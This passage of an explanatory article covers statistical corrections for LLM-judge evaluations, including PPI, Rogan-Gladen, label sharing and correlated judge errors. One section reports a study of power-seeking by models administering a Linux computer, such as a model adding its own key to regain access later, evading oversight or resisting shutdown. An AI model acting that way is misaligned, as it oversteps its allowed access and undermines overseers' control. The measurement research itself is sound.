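The comparison also covers only the basic form of PPI. *Prediction-Powered Inference* treats differences between the reference and test sets separately. Its method for a changed mix of labels works only when the labels fall into separate categories, as yes/no verdicts do, according to *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025).

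### Judges that give grades

The Rogan-Gladen correction can be extended to grades by replacing its two error rates with a table of how often the judge gives each grade to answers that deserve each grade. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge grading 1,000 papers on a six-step scale. Like some human raters, the judge favoured the middle grades. On average, it gave "weak accept" to 312 papers when 250 deserved it, and "strong reject" to 40 when 50 deserved it. Correction with 200 reference labels changed these counts to 265 and 54.

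The corrected counts varied more between repetitions than the raw counts did, up to five times as much. Correcting scores on a six-step scale requires estimating 36 rates, and rare grades supply few examples. Teams may have to merge those grades before correcting the scores.

### Search results checked against sales

Divekar and Majumder (2026), in *PRECISE*, used PPI to choose between versions of a product search at Amazon. The search served an Indian shopping app where many customers type Hindi words in Latin letters. One new version used a language model to translate these queries into English and correct errors. A more elaborate version also kept Indian terms such as "kurti", a kind of tunic, because product listings use them.

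The researchers measured the share of each query's first four results that were relevant. People labelled the results for 100 queries, and Claude 3 Sonnet judged the results for about 8,400 others. For each result, the model gave a verdict and a confidence level, which the researchers converted into a probability that the result was relevant. They averaged these probabilities to get the query's score.

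They then ran an A/B test, which gives different customers different versions and compares what they do.

| | Original queries | Translated | Translated, Indian terms kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 61.1% | 65.7% | 63.6% |
| Judge alone | 74.9% | 77.4% | 77.6% |
| PPI with λ = 0.95 | 55.3% | 60.3% | 59.4% |
| Change in daily sales | | +4.1% | +1.7% |

(The researchers shifted the relevance figures by an undisclosed amount to keep the real ones confidential.)

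The judge's scores alone narrowly favored the elaborate version, while the PPI estimates favored plain translation, which later sold more. The PPI estimates are lower than the human averages because the judge scored the 100 labelled queries higher than the rest, which suggests the labelled queries were easier.

The A/B test supports the human labels at least as strongly as it supports Divekar and Majumder's method, though they present it as confirmation of the method. They estimated relevance for the first one, two and four results, under a strict standard and a loose one. Plain translation ranked first in all six cases using the human labels alone, but in only three using PPI. Apart from the case in the table, the two PPI estimates never differed by more than 0.4 points. A smaller λ would have given the human labels more weight. Sales depend on more than relevance, so one A/B test is limited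 evidence about any of these estimates.

The judge alone could not separate the versions. In a later summary, *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) attributes this to similar inflation of all their scores, but equal inflation cancels when two scores are compared. The judge's scores more likely did not capture the difference between the two new versions. For example, the judge was instructed to accept partial matches, which the strict human standard rejected.

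The judge's offset also depends on which standard is used. For the original queries, the judge's score of 74.9% is about 14 points above the human average under the strict standard. It is about 18 points below the human average of 93.0% under the loose standard, which also accepts partial matches.

### Correcting the rate of a rare behaviour

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) used the Rogan-Gladen correction to measure power-seeking, defined as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting shutdown beyond what a task requires. In the study, seven models administered a Linux computer. For instance, a model told to set up remote login might also add its own key so it could get back in later.

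Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also one of the models tested, judged 2,800 completed tasks and flagged 51 (1.82%) for power-seeking. Two researchers reviewed all 51 and judged 11 to be false alarms. They also reviewed 51 randomly chosen tasks that the judge had not flagged and found no power-seeking.

Sampling by verdict makes sense for a rare behaviour, because 102 tasks chosen at random would have included only about two flagged ones. But it distorts the error rates, because the sample contains every false alarm but fewer than 2% of the tasks that the judge cleared. Of the 102 reviewed tasks, 62 were harmless, and the judge had cleared 51 of these, giving an apparent specificity of 0.82. With a sensitivity of 1, the formula gives (0.018 + 0.82 − 1)/0.82, or about −20%, which is impossible.

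The remedy is to weight each reviewed task by the number of tasks it represents. Azarm and colleagues effectively did this by assuming that all 2,749 unflagged tasks were harmless. This gives a specificity of 2,749/2,760, or 0.996, and a corrected rate of 1.43%. Dividing the 40 confirmed cases by 2,800 gives the same result, so the formula isn't needed for the overall rate.

| Model | Judge's rate | Corrected rate |
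|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.0% | 5.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.0% | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.78% |
| Grok 4 | 1.3% | 0.78% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.8% | 0.28% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.0% | 0.00% |

The correction lowers each model's rate by about half a percentage point or less. For Grok 4 Fast, the formula gives a slightly negative rate, which the table lists as zero.

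These figures are based on the assumption that the judge raises false alarms equally often for every model. This may not hold for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often started on tasks before anyone had assigned them. The judge flagged some of this behaviour as power-seeking, but the researchers attributed it to hallucination. If 8 of the 11 false alarms came from this model's roughly 24 flagged tasks, its rate would be 4.0% instead of 5.56%, and the correction would have lowered the other models' rates too much. The researchers had reviewed every flagged task, so they could have avoided the assumption by counting the confirmed cases for each model.

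The overall rate also depends heavily on the judge having missed nothing in the 51 unflagged tasks. If one of them had contained power-seeking, it would have represented about 54 tasks and raised the estimate from 1.4% to 3.4%. Azarm and colleagues reviewed more unflagged tasks, without reporting how many, and still found no power-seeking. In a separate check, the judge flagged all 40 runs in which they had explicitly told a model to seek power. It therefore detects blatant cases, but power-seeking may be subtler when a model has no such instructions.

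## How many human labels does a correction need, and when does it mislead?

The human labels used to compute a corrected average limit its precision. With a few hundred labels, some corrections are less precise than averaging those labels and ignoring the judge. A precise correction can still be wrong, especially when a team estimates the judge's error rates on one model's answers and applies them to another's.

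### What 200 labels buy

In the earlier example, half of a model's answers are good, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so it accepts 60% of all answers. People label 200 randomly chosen answers and find 100 good and 100 bad. The judge grades so many other answers that the sampling noise in its raw acceptance rate is negligible.

Write t for the true rate, n for the number of human labels and r for the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. The squared standard errors are

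- human labels alone: t(1 − t) / n
- PPI: (share of answers on which judge and people disagree − offset²) / n
- PPI++ with the best weight: t(1 − t)(1 − r²) / n
- Rogan-Gladen: (t² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / good labels + (1 − t)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / bad labels) / J²

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives versions of these formulas that also include the noise from a limited number of judge verdicts. That noise is usually small. With 10,000 verdicts, it raises the Rogan-Gladen standard error in the example from 4.56 to 4.64 points.

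The numbers work out as follows:

- Human labels alone give 0.25/200 = 0.00125, a standard error of 3.5 points.
- The judge wrongly accepts 15% of all answers and wrongly rejects 5%, and its offset is 0.10. PPI therefore gives (0.20 − 0.01)/200 = 0.00095, or 3.1 points.
- The squared correlation r² is J² × t(1 − t) / (raw rate × (1 − raw rate)) = 0.36 × 0.25/0.24 = 0.375. PPI++ gives 0.25 × 0.625/200 = 0.00078, or 2.8 points.
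- Rogan-Gladen gives (0.25 × 0.09/100 + 0.25 × 0.21/100)/0.36 = 0.0021, or 4.6 points.

| Method | Standard error with 200 labels | Labels that would be as precise without a judge | Labels needed for a standard error of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.5 points | 200 | 625 |
| PPI | 3.1 points | 263 | 475 |
| PPI++ | 2.8 points | 320 | 391 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 4.6 points | 120 | 1,042 |

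Even with unlimited judge verdicts, the best method makes an estimate from 200 human labels only as precise as one from 320 human labels alone. Rogan-Gladen reduces the precision to that of 120 labels, so a team that wants only this model's rate would do better to average the 200 human labels and ignore the judge than to apply that correction.

### Why a poor judge hurts one formula more than another

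The Rogan-Gladen correction divides by J, which also divides every error in the estimated sensitivity and specificity by J, so the squared standard error grows with 1/J². PPI++ doesn't divide by J. As the judge gets worse, the best weight on the judge's labels falls towards zero and the estimate approaches the average of the human labels. The table shows standard errors in points for judges with equal sensitivity and specificity, again with 200 human labels and half the answers good. Human labels alone give a standard error of 3.5 points in every row.

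| Sensitivity and specificity | J | Rogan-Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 17.3 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

A noisy correction can be worse than none. If 70% of the answers are good, the example judge accepts 72%, so its raw rate is only 2 points too high. The Rogan-Gladen correction with 200 labels removes that offset on average, but its estimate has a standard error of about 4 points. Matthias Greiner described this problem for disease surveys in 2003. However, the team doesn't know beforehand that the offset is this small.

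### Which answers should people label?

The Rogan-Gladen formula has separate terms for good and bad answers, so the split of labels between them affects its precision. The standard error is smallest when

good labels : bad labels = t × √(sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)) : (1 − t) × √(specificity × (1 − specificity))

In the example, this means 79 good answers and 121 bad ones, because the specificity is closer to one half and therefore harder to estimate. This barely reduces the standard error, from 4.56 points to 4.47.

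The split matters more when most answers are good. If 90% are good, the best split is 171 good answers and 29 bad ones, which gives a standard error of 3.7 points, compared with 4.6 for an equal split. A random sample of 200 would contain about 180 good answers and 20 bad ones, with a standard error of 3.8, so random sampling is nearly as precise as the best split. It is also simpler, because nobody knows whether an answer is good until a person has labelled it. A team could look for bad answers among those the judge rejected, but it would then have to reweight the labels, as in the power-seeking study.

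### What is the best any method can do?

Chen and colleagues prove that, for yes/no labels and large samples, PPI++ with the best weight has the smallest standard error that any well-behaved estimator can achieve from these data. Maximum likelihood, which finds the true rate and error rates that make all the labels and verdicts most probable, has the same standard error. Plain PPI is less precise, and Rogan-Gladen is less precise still for every imperfect judge with a positive J. These results assume that people label a random sample of the answers under test.

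If the judge gives grades instead of verdicts, PPI++ is no longer always the best method, because it assumes that the human score rises by the same amount with each step in the judge's grade. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge whose top grade went to answers with much higher human scores than this assumption implies. PPI++ was still correct on average, but estimating the mean human score separately for each grade gave narrower intervals.

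Another test of the methods used Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. A random 10% of the votes served as the human labels, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judged the rest, and this was repeated with 1,000 random splits. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide on average and contained the true win rate about 90% of the time. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which covers most of the possible range.

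The judges' J was between 0.14 and 0.46, so they could add little information. By the usual formula, a plain average of 41 to 49 votes has a 90% interval at most 24 to 26 points wide, which is slightly narrower than the PPI++ intervals. The test shows that PPI++ uses a weak judge safely, but it doesn't show that the judge reduced the number of labels needed.

### A limit of a factor of two

PPI++ makes n human labels worth n/(1 − r²), so r² must reach one half to double their value. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method that is right on average can reduce the number of human labels by more than half, however many verdicts the judge supplies. A slightly weaker version holds for judges that give scores instead of verdicts.

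If a judge does better than chance but its verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers, at most half of its rejections are correct. For example, suppose the model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and the judge gets 900 of its 1,000 verdicts right. If the judge catches all 100 bad answers, its 100 mistakes must all be rejections of good answers, so half of its 200 rejections are wrong. If it catches only 60, it wrongly accepts the other 40. Its remaining 60 mistakes must be rejections of good answers, so half of its 120 rejections are wrong.

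The best case is the judge that catches all 100. Its sensitivity of 0.89 and specificity of 1 give an r² of 0.44, which makes each human label worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. In general, by this argument, that factor is at most twice the model's accuracy, so it never exceeds two.

With labels from a random sample, the squared standard error of Rogan-Gladen is that of PPI++ divided by r². Rogan-Gladen is therefore more precise than human labels alone only if r² is above one half, which the limit rules out for a judge no better than the model.

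In practice the savings are smaller. The example judge makes each human label worth 1.6 labels when half the model's answers are good, but only 1.3 when 90% are, because it has fewer bad answers to catch and more good ones to reject by mistake. Dorner and colleagues tested real judges on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. They found savings above a factor of two only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

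They also show how a weaker judge's raw scores can misrank models. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes/no questions, gets 80 right, and grades other models against its own answers. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 others, and model B gets the same 80 right plus 15 others. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it marks a model right only when the model makes the same mistake. A therefore scores 95 and B scores 85, although B is the better model. If every model tested is right wherever the judge is right, the judge's scores reverse the entire ranking.

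Even a judge that agrees with people on 85% of answers can overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15, so its raw scores are only guaranteed to rank two models correctly if they are more than 30 points apart.

### Assuming bounds on the judge's error rates

The factor of two comes from having to estimate the judge's error rates. If a team knew them exactly, each verdict would be worth r² human labels, which follows from a formula in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026). With the example judge, 200 human labels and 10,000 verdicts would then be worth 200 + 0.375 × 10,000 = 3,950 labels. When the team has to estimate the rates from the 200 labels, the same data are worth about 316.

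Nobody knows the rates exactly, and assuming a wrong value introduces an error that more data will not remove. If the team assumes a sensitivity of 0.9 when it is really 0.85, the estimate in the example will be about 4 points too low. Which rate matters more depends on how common failures are. If 2% of answers fail, a mistake in the assumed false-alarm rate shifts the estimate 49 times as much as an equal mistake in the assumed sensitivity.

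Shen and colleagues therefore assume only a range for the judge's sensitivity and specificity. They use the human labels to calculate a 75% credible interval for each, which has a 75% probability of containing the rate if all values were equally plausible beforehand. For a judge that accepts 90 of 100 good answers and rejects 70 of 100 bad ones, this restricts sensitivity to about 0.86–0.93 and specificity to about 0.64–0.75. They then search within these bounds for the most probable true rate and error rates. The intervals narrow as human labels accumulate.

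This estimate is slightly biased, so Dorner and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to it. Shen and colleagues tested whether the reduction in noise outweighs the bias by estimating how often a small model misclassified toxic comments and how often Alpaca-7B gave unsafe replies. The bounds reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++, which is like having 10% more labels.

Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and estimating separate bounds for each group helped more. It reduced the mean squared error by up to 23% on the toxic comments and by more than 30% on the unsafe replies when labels were scarce. A 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 43% more labels. Part of this gain comes from the grouping rather than the bounds, because the judge's confidence contains information that the verdict alone does not.

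The theory covers only fixed assumed values, and it predicts that a wrong one eventually does worse than the unbounded method as labels accumulate. In the experiments, the bounds come from the same labels that the program then uses to estimate the true rate. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't cover this reuse.

### Borrowing error rates from another model

Reusing one model's labels for another saves money, but with the Rogan-Gladen correction it is safe only if the judge has the same error rates on both models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when the rates differ.

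If both models share the same estimated error rates, the specificity cancels from the difference between their corrected rates:

corrected gap = raw gap / J

Every other estimator that shares the labels must also divide by J. With shared labels, PPI++ is correct on average only if its weight is 1/J, and it then gives the same result as Rogan-Gladen.

If the rates differ, the correction enlarges the difference. Suppose the labels come from model B and the team applies them to model A. With "change" meaning the judge's rate on A minus its rate on B,

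error in A's corrected rate = (A's true rate × change in sensitivity − (1 − A's true rate) × change in specificity) / J on B

For example, if 80% of A's answers are good, J on B is 0.6, and the judge accepts 85% of A's good answers instead of 90%, the error is 0.8 × (−0.05)/0.6. A's corrected rate is then 6.7 points too low. If J were 0.2, it would be 20 points too low.

Fiedler simulated two models with a true gap of 5 points and a judge whose sensitivity and specificity were equal. In one set of simulations, J was 0.05 higher on the better model, and its overall level varied. The 95% intervals from shared labels missed the true gap too often even at moderate J, and the error grew as J fell. In another set, J was 0.3 on the weaker model, and the difference in J between the models rose from zero. When that difference reached 0.3, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw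 scores. PPI++ with separate labels for each model remained reliable throughout. Rogan-Gladen with separate labels avoided most of the bias but was much noisier.

### A confident answer with the wrong sign

Fiedler then compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice exam. Each judge saw a model's reasoning without the final answer letter and decided whether the reasoning led to the right answer. The answer key supplied the true labels. A third of the questions were the reference set and the rest were the test set. The reference set had about 430 questions in maths and 240 in biology.

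The shared correction used only labels for Qwen, as if Qwen were the existing model and Gemma a new one. PPI++ had the same number of labels, half for each model, while Rogan-Gladen with separate labels had twice as many. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Subject | True gap | Raw | Rogan-Gladen, shared | Rogan-Gladen, separate | PPI++ |
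|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +0.3 | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 (−1.4 to +6.4) | +12.6 (−7.1 to +37.4) | −13.0 (−45.7 to +24.5) | +1.1 (−7.7 to +10.3) |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 (+5.6 to +12.8) | +20.8 (+12.2 to +31.9) | −7.3 (−29.1 to +12.2) | +4.4 (−4.9 to +13.3) |

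In biology, Gemma was better by 4.8 points, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. The raw scores also wrongly put Gemma behind, and the correction increased the error. With the other judge, Gemma 4 31B, the gap was also negative, at −11.5 points raw and −21.8 corrected.

The main cause was a difference in sensitivity. In biology, Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. J on Qwen was 0.38, so the formula predicts that shared labels would underestimate Gemma's accuracy by about 46 points. Gemma's corrected accuracy was 24%, while its true accuracy was 77%. Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may have been fair criticism, because a model can reach the right letter through poor reasoning, and a judge that rejects the answer for that reason is still marked wrong under the answer key.

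In biology, PPI++ got the sign of the gap right but overestimated its size. It produced four intervals, one for each combination of judge and reference set size, and three of them missed the true value. Fiedler attributes this to the judges' low quality, but it could also be chance. PPI++ relies mostly on the human average when the judge is poor, and all four estimates came from the same random split of the questions. If the reference questions happened to suit Gemma, all four would be too high.

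The accurate raw gap in law was luck. Mistral Large overrated both models by similar amounts, so the offsets cancelled.

### Checks before trusting a correction

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J between the models, with confidence intervals. A low J is a sign that the corrected rates will be unstable, and sharing labels between the models is risky if the difference is clearly above or below zero. In biology, J was 0.09 on Gemma and 0.38 on Qwen, and the interval for the difference excluded zero, so both problems could be seen before anyone calculated a correction.

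Sharing a correction can still be unsafe when the measured difference is near zero. In maths, the interval for the difference ran from −0.25 to +0.02, and the shared correction still gave a clearly negative gap between two equally good models. That interval is too wide to rule out a harmful difference. With 100 good and 100 bad labelled answers from each model, the example judge's difference in J has a 95% interval of about ±0.15. Narrowing it to ±0.05 would take about 960 good and 960 bad answers per model, many more labels than sharing was supposed to save. The check is therefore worthwhile only if the team will use the same judge for many comparisons between similar models.

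Opposite differences in sensitivity and specificity can also cancel out in J. If sensitivity is 0.1 higher and specificity 0.1 lower on one model than on another, J is the same for both, but sharing labels between them causes an error of 0.1/J. This nearly happened in Engineering, where Mistral Large's specificity was 0.16 lower on Gemma and its sensitivity was 0.06 higher. The interval for the difference in J included zero, but the interval for the difference in specificity did not. A team should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, which is possible with Fiedler's checklist because it includes both.

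When the checks fail, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the estimator with the most convenient result. When they pass and the team can collect labels for each model, PPI++ with separate labels was the most reliable choice in these tests.

### Calibrating within groups of answers

All these methods correct an average and leave the individual verdicts unchanged. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) instead describes CaLLM, which corrects the judge's stated confidence on each pair of answers. It aims for multicalibration, which means that the confidence matches how often people choose an answer within every group of pairs as well as overall. For example, a judge might give the first answer an 80% chance of winning whenever it is much longer, while people choose it in 65% of those pairs. The correction would lower the confidence to 65% for those pairs only.

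The program searches the difference between the two answers' embeddings, together with the judge's confidence, for regions where the confidence is consistently too high or too low, so it doesn't need a list of groups. This provably controls the offset in any group whose pattern of errors can be recovered from the embeddings, but the offset can remain in other groups.

The experiments tested CaLLM on five sets of human preferences, with the open model Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge. The error measure was the largest calibration error in groups defined by position, length and model family. CaLLM reduced the median error by about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for family compared with the uncorrected judge. On PKU, a dataset of safety-related prompts, CaLLM's length error was 5.6%, compared with 19.2% for the next best method. The judge's accuracy on PKU rose from 63% to 69%, and the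 average gain across the five datasets was 4.6 points.

Giving the program information about a known group still helped. Adding position, length and family as inputs reduced the length error by another 32% on average. On RewardBench, two methods designed for position bias beat CaLLM until it received the position groups.

These results required far more labels than correcting an average does. The experiments used four-fifths of each dataset for calibration, which was about 59,000 comparisons for PKU. On MT-Bench, with about 570 calibration comparisons, the position error was still 13.4% and accuracy only matched the best alternative. The guarantees are also weaker for rare groups, which have few labels.

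Calibrating against human choices keeps the part of a preference for length that people share, which a correction based on length alone can't do. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a method that models a judge's preference for length and removes it when picking the best answers from a set. The method helped on a benchmark where length was unrelated to quality. It made results worse on SummEval, a set of rated summaries where length correlated with the human score at 0.79. On Nectar, which has seven answers to each prompt, the method lowered the share of the top two answers found from 58% to 52%. But GPT-4 ranked the Nectar answers and favours detail, so the drop may partly reflect GPT-4's own preference.

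## Can an offset be estimated without trusted labels?

A correction based on human labels treats those labels as true, so it passes on any offset they have. Some methods use no reference labels and instead estimate each judge's accuracy from how often the judges agree. These methods assume that judges make independent mistakes, but language models often make the same ones.

### A correction inherits its reference's offset

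Suppose a judge's scores are too high by o on average, and the reference labels are too high by s. Then

- judge's average = true average + o
- reference average = true average + s
- measured gap = o − s
- corrected average = true average + o − (o − s) = true average + s

The correction replaces the judge's offset with the reference's. For example, suppose a set of answers deserves an average score of 6.0, but the judge and the human graders all overrate confident prose. If the judge's average is 6.5 and the graders' average is 6.2, the measured gap is 0.3 and the corrected average is 6.2, which is still 0.2 too high.

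If the gap has a standard deviation of 1 across answers, 25 reference labels typically give a 95% interval of about 5.8 to 6.6, which contains the true value. With 2,500 labels, the interval narrows to about 6.16 to 6.24 and excludes the true value. Checking the correction on fresh answers won't reveal the problem if the same graders label them, because those labels are also 0.2 too high.

When the judge and the graders have the same offset, the gap between their scores is zero and the judge appears to need no correction. When only the graders have an offset, the correction makes an accurate judge wrong.

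In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. The researchers then used strong models' answers as the answer key for the others. Each strong model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. As in Dorner and colleagues' example, such a judge accepts mistakes that match its own and rejects right answers to questions it got wrong.

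### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked on a similar problem in medicine. Observers make mistakes when they record facts about a patient, and often nobody knows the true answer. Their method estimates each observer's error rates anyway. Applied to judges, it works like this:

1. Guess the true label of every answer, for instance by majority vote.
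2. Treat the guesses as true and calculate each judge's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is good, which gives more weight to the more accurate judges.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

The standard version assumes that the judges' errors are independent given the true label. For example, if one judge wrongly accepts a bad answer, the others must be no more likely to accept it than they are to accept bad answers in general.

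Three equally accurate judges show why this can work. Suppose half the answers are good and each judge is right with probability a, whether the answer is good or bad. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for the accuracy gives

a = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

If three equally accurate judges agree pairwise on 68% of answers, each judge's accuracy is (1 + √(2 × 0.68 − 1)) / 2 = 80%. If the judges differ in accuracy, the three pairwise agreement rates are enough to solve for their three accuracies.

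The equation has a second solution, 20%, because judges that are usually wrong agree just as often as judges that are usually right, so the team has to assume that its judges do better than chance. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tested a related method for repeated verdicts in 42 settings. The method separated right answers from wrong ones poorly when Youden's J was below about 0.2, and it reversed the ranking when J was zero or negative. A small labelled sample can show in advance whether J is too low, but this requires trusted labels.

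A method by Hui and Walter needs only two tests, provided that researchers use both on two populations. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists its assumptions: the disease is more common in one population than in the other, each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both, and the tests' errors are independent. For judges, the populations could be the answers of two models. If p is the share of a model's answers that are good, then

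share accepted by both judges = sensitivity₁ × sensitivity₂ × p + (1 − specificity₁) × (1 − specificity₂) × (1 − p)

Similar formulas give the shares for the other three combinations of verdicts. The four shares add up to one, so each model gives three independent equations and two models give six. The six unknowns are two sensitivities, two specificities and two shares of good answers. The equations can determine all six, but no data remain to test the assumptions.

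Those assumptions can easily fail for language models. In Fiedler's biology test, one judge accepted 98.8% of one model's correct answers and 74.6% of another's, so its sensitivity differed between the two populations. Independence fails when two tests work in the same way. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* adds terms for the dependence between two laboratory tests that measure the same biological process. Such choices affect the estimates, which always depend to some extent on the statistical model (*Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae*).

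### What shared errors do to the estimate

Suppose the three judges are still 80% accurate but make many of their mistakes on the same answers, which raises the agreement between each pair to 82%. The formula now gives an estimated accuracy of (1 + √0.64)/2, or 90%. The table compares these judges with three independent judges whose true accuracy is 90%.

| | Independent judges, 90% accurate | Judges with shared errors, 80% accurate |
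|---|---|---|
| Agreement between each pair | 82% | 82% |
| Answers on which all three agree | 73% | 73% |
| Unanimous verdicts that are right | 99.9% | 86% |

In the last column, all three judges are wrong on 10% of the answers, two are wrong on 3% and one is wrong on 24%. If these errors are equally common on good and bad answers, every combination of verdicts is as common as with the independent judges. Collecting more verdicts therefore only makes the team more confident in the 90% figure.

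With more judges, the pattern of votes can reveal some of the dependence between them. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) describes a method that models this dependence instead of assuming the judges are independent. But when every judge makes the same mistake about an answer, the votes look the same as when every judge is right.

### How often models share errors

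Early evidence came from ensembles of reward models, which average several models' scores so that one model's errors matter less. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then trained each one as a reward model five times on the same human preferences.

Ensembles of reward models helped on a summarisation task. The summaries that a single large reward model picked by best-of-n selection beat the starting policy's ordinary summaries 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of five reward models with the same pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble whose members had different pretraining raised it to 90%. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the ensembles' errors.

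The ensembles still had offsets that all their members shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat policy on an ensemble's score, the proportion of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. The labels had not favoured lists, so the reward models must have generalised in the same wrong way. Summaries doubled in length, which exaggerated the labels' slight preference for longer ones. Using a more cautious score than the average, such as the lowest in the ensemble, can't remove an error common to all the members.

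Constant offsets cancel when a single reward model compares answers, but they matter in an ensemble because they affect which member has the lowest or the median score. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small training penalty that pulled the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

More recent studies measure how strongly judges' errors are correlated. In the example with 82% agreement, the correlation between two judges' errors is 0.44. For n equally correlated judges, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would estimate an average with the same precision:

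effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × error correlation)

As the number of judges, n, grows, the effective number of independent judges approaches one divided by the correlation. With a correlation of 0.44, it stays below 2.3 however many judges are added.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Their answers were compared with the label most often chosen by 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time instead of the predicted 99.99%. Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting recovered at most 11% of the panel's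 shortfall, even with access to the correct answers. However, a third of the items were drawn from those that people disagreed on most, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on pairs of answers from RewardBench:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
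| Five small open models, two prompts each | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| All six frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 |

Using frontier judges from different companies did not help, because they shared errors about as much as the Gemini models did with each other. Frontier models shared far fewer errors with small open models (a correlation of 0.07). Adding five small open judges to the six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges to 3.8 and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. That was still below the 93.3% reached by GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

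Ignoring these correlations can also make a weak result look significant. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 pairs and tested whether the ten small-model judges favoured the better answers. Counting every vote as independent gave a significant result for 79% of the sets, compared with 52% when each pair counted once.

Wrong reference labels could explain part of the frontier models' high error correlation. When a label is wrong, every judge that gets the item right is counted as making the same error. Suppose judges err independently on 5% of items, and 3% of the labels are wrong. The judges will appear 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.33. If instead 5% of the labels are wrong and the judges err on 3% of items, the apparent accuracy is the same, but the correlation is 0.59. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed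 the correlation for small open models. Those models make many more errors of their own than frontier models do, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

Shared errors also appear in specialised subjects. When models answered multiple-choice questions about Colombian law incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

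Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' accuracy and identify their shared errors. A team that follows this recommendation would still need some reference labels, even if it adopted a panel of judges to avoid collecting them.

### When judges agree with a model's description of itself

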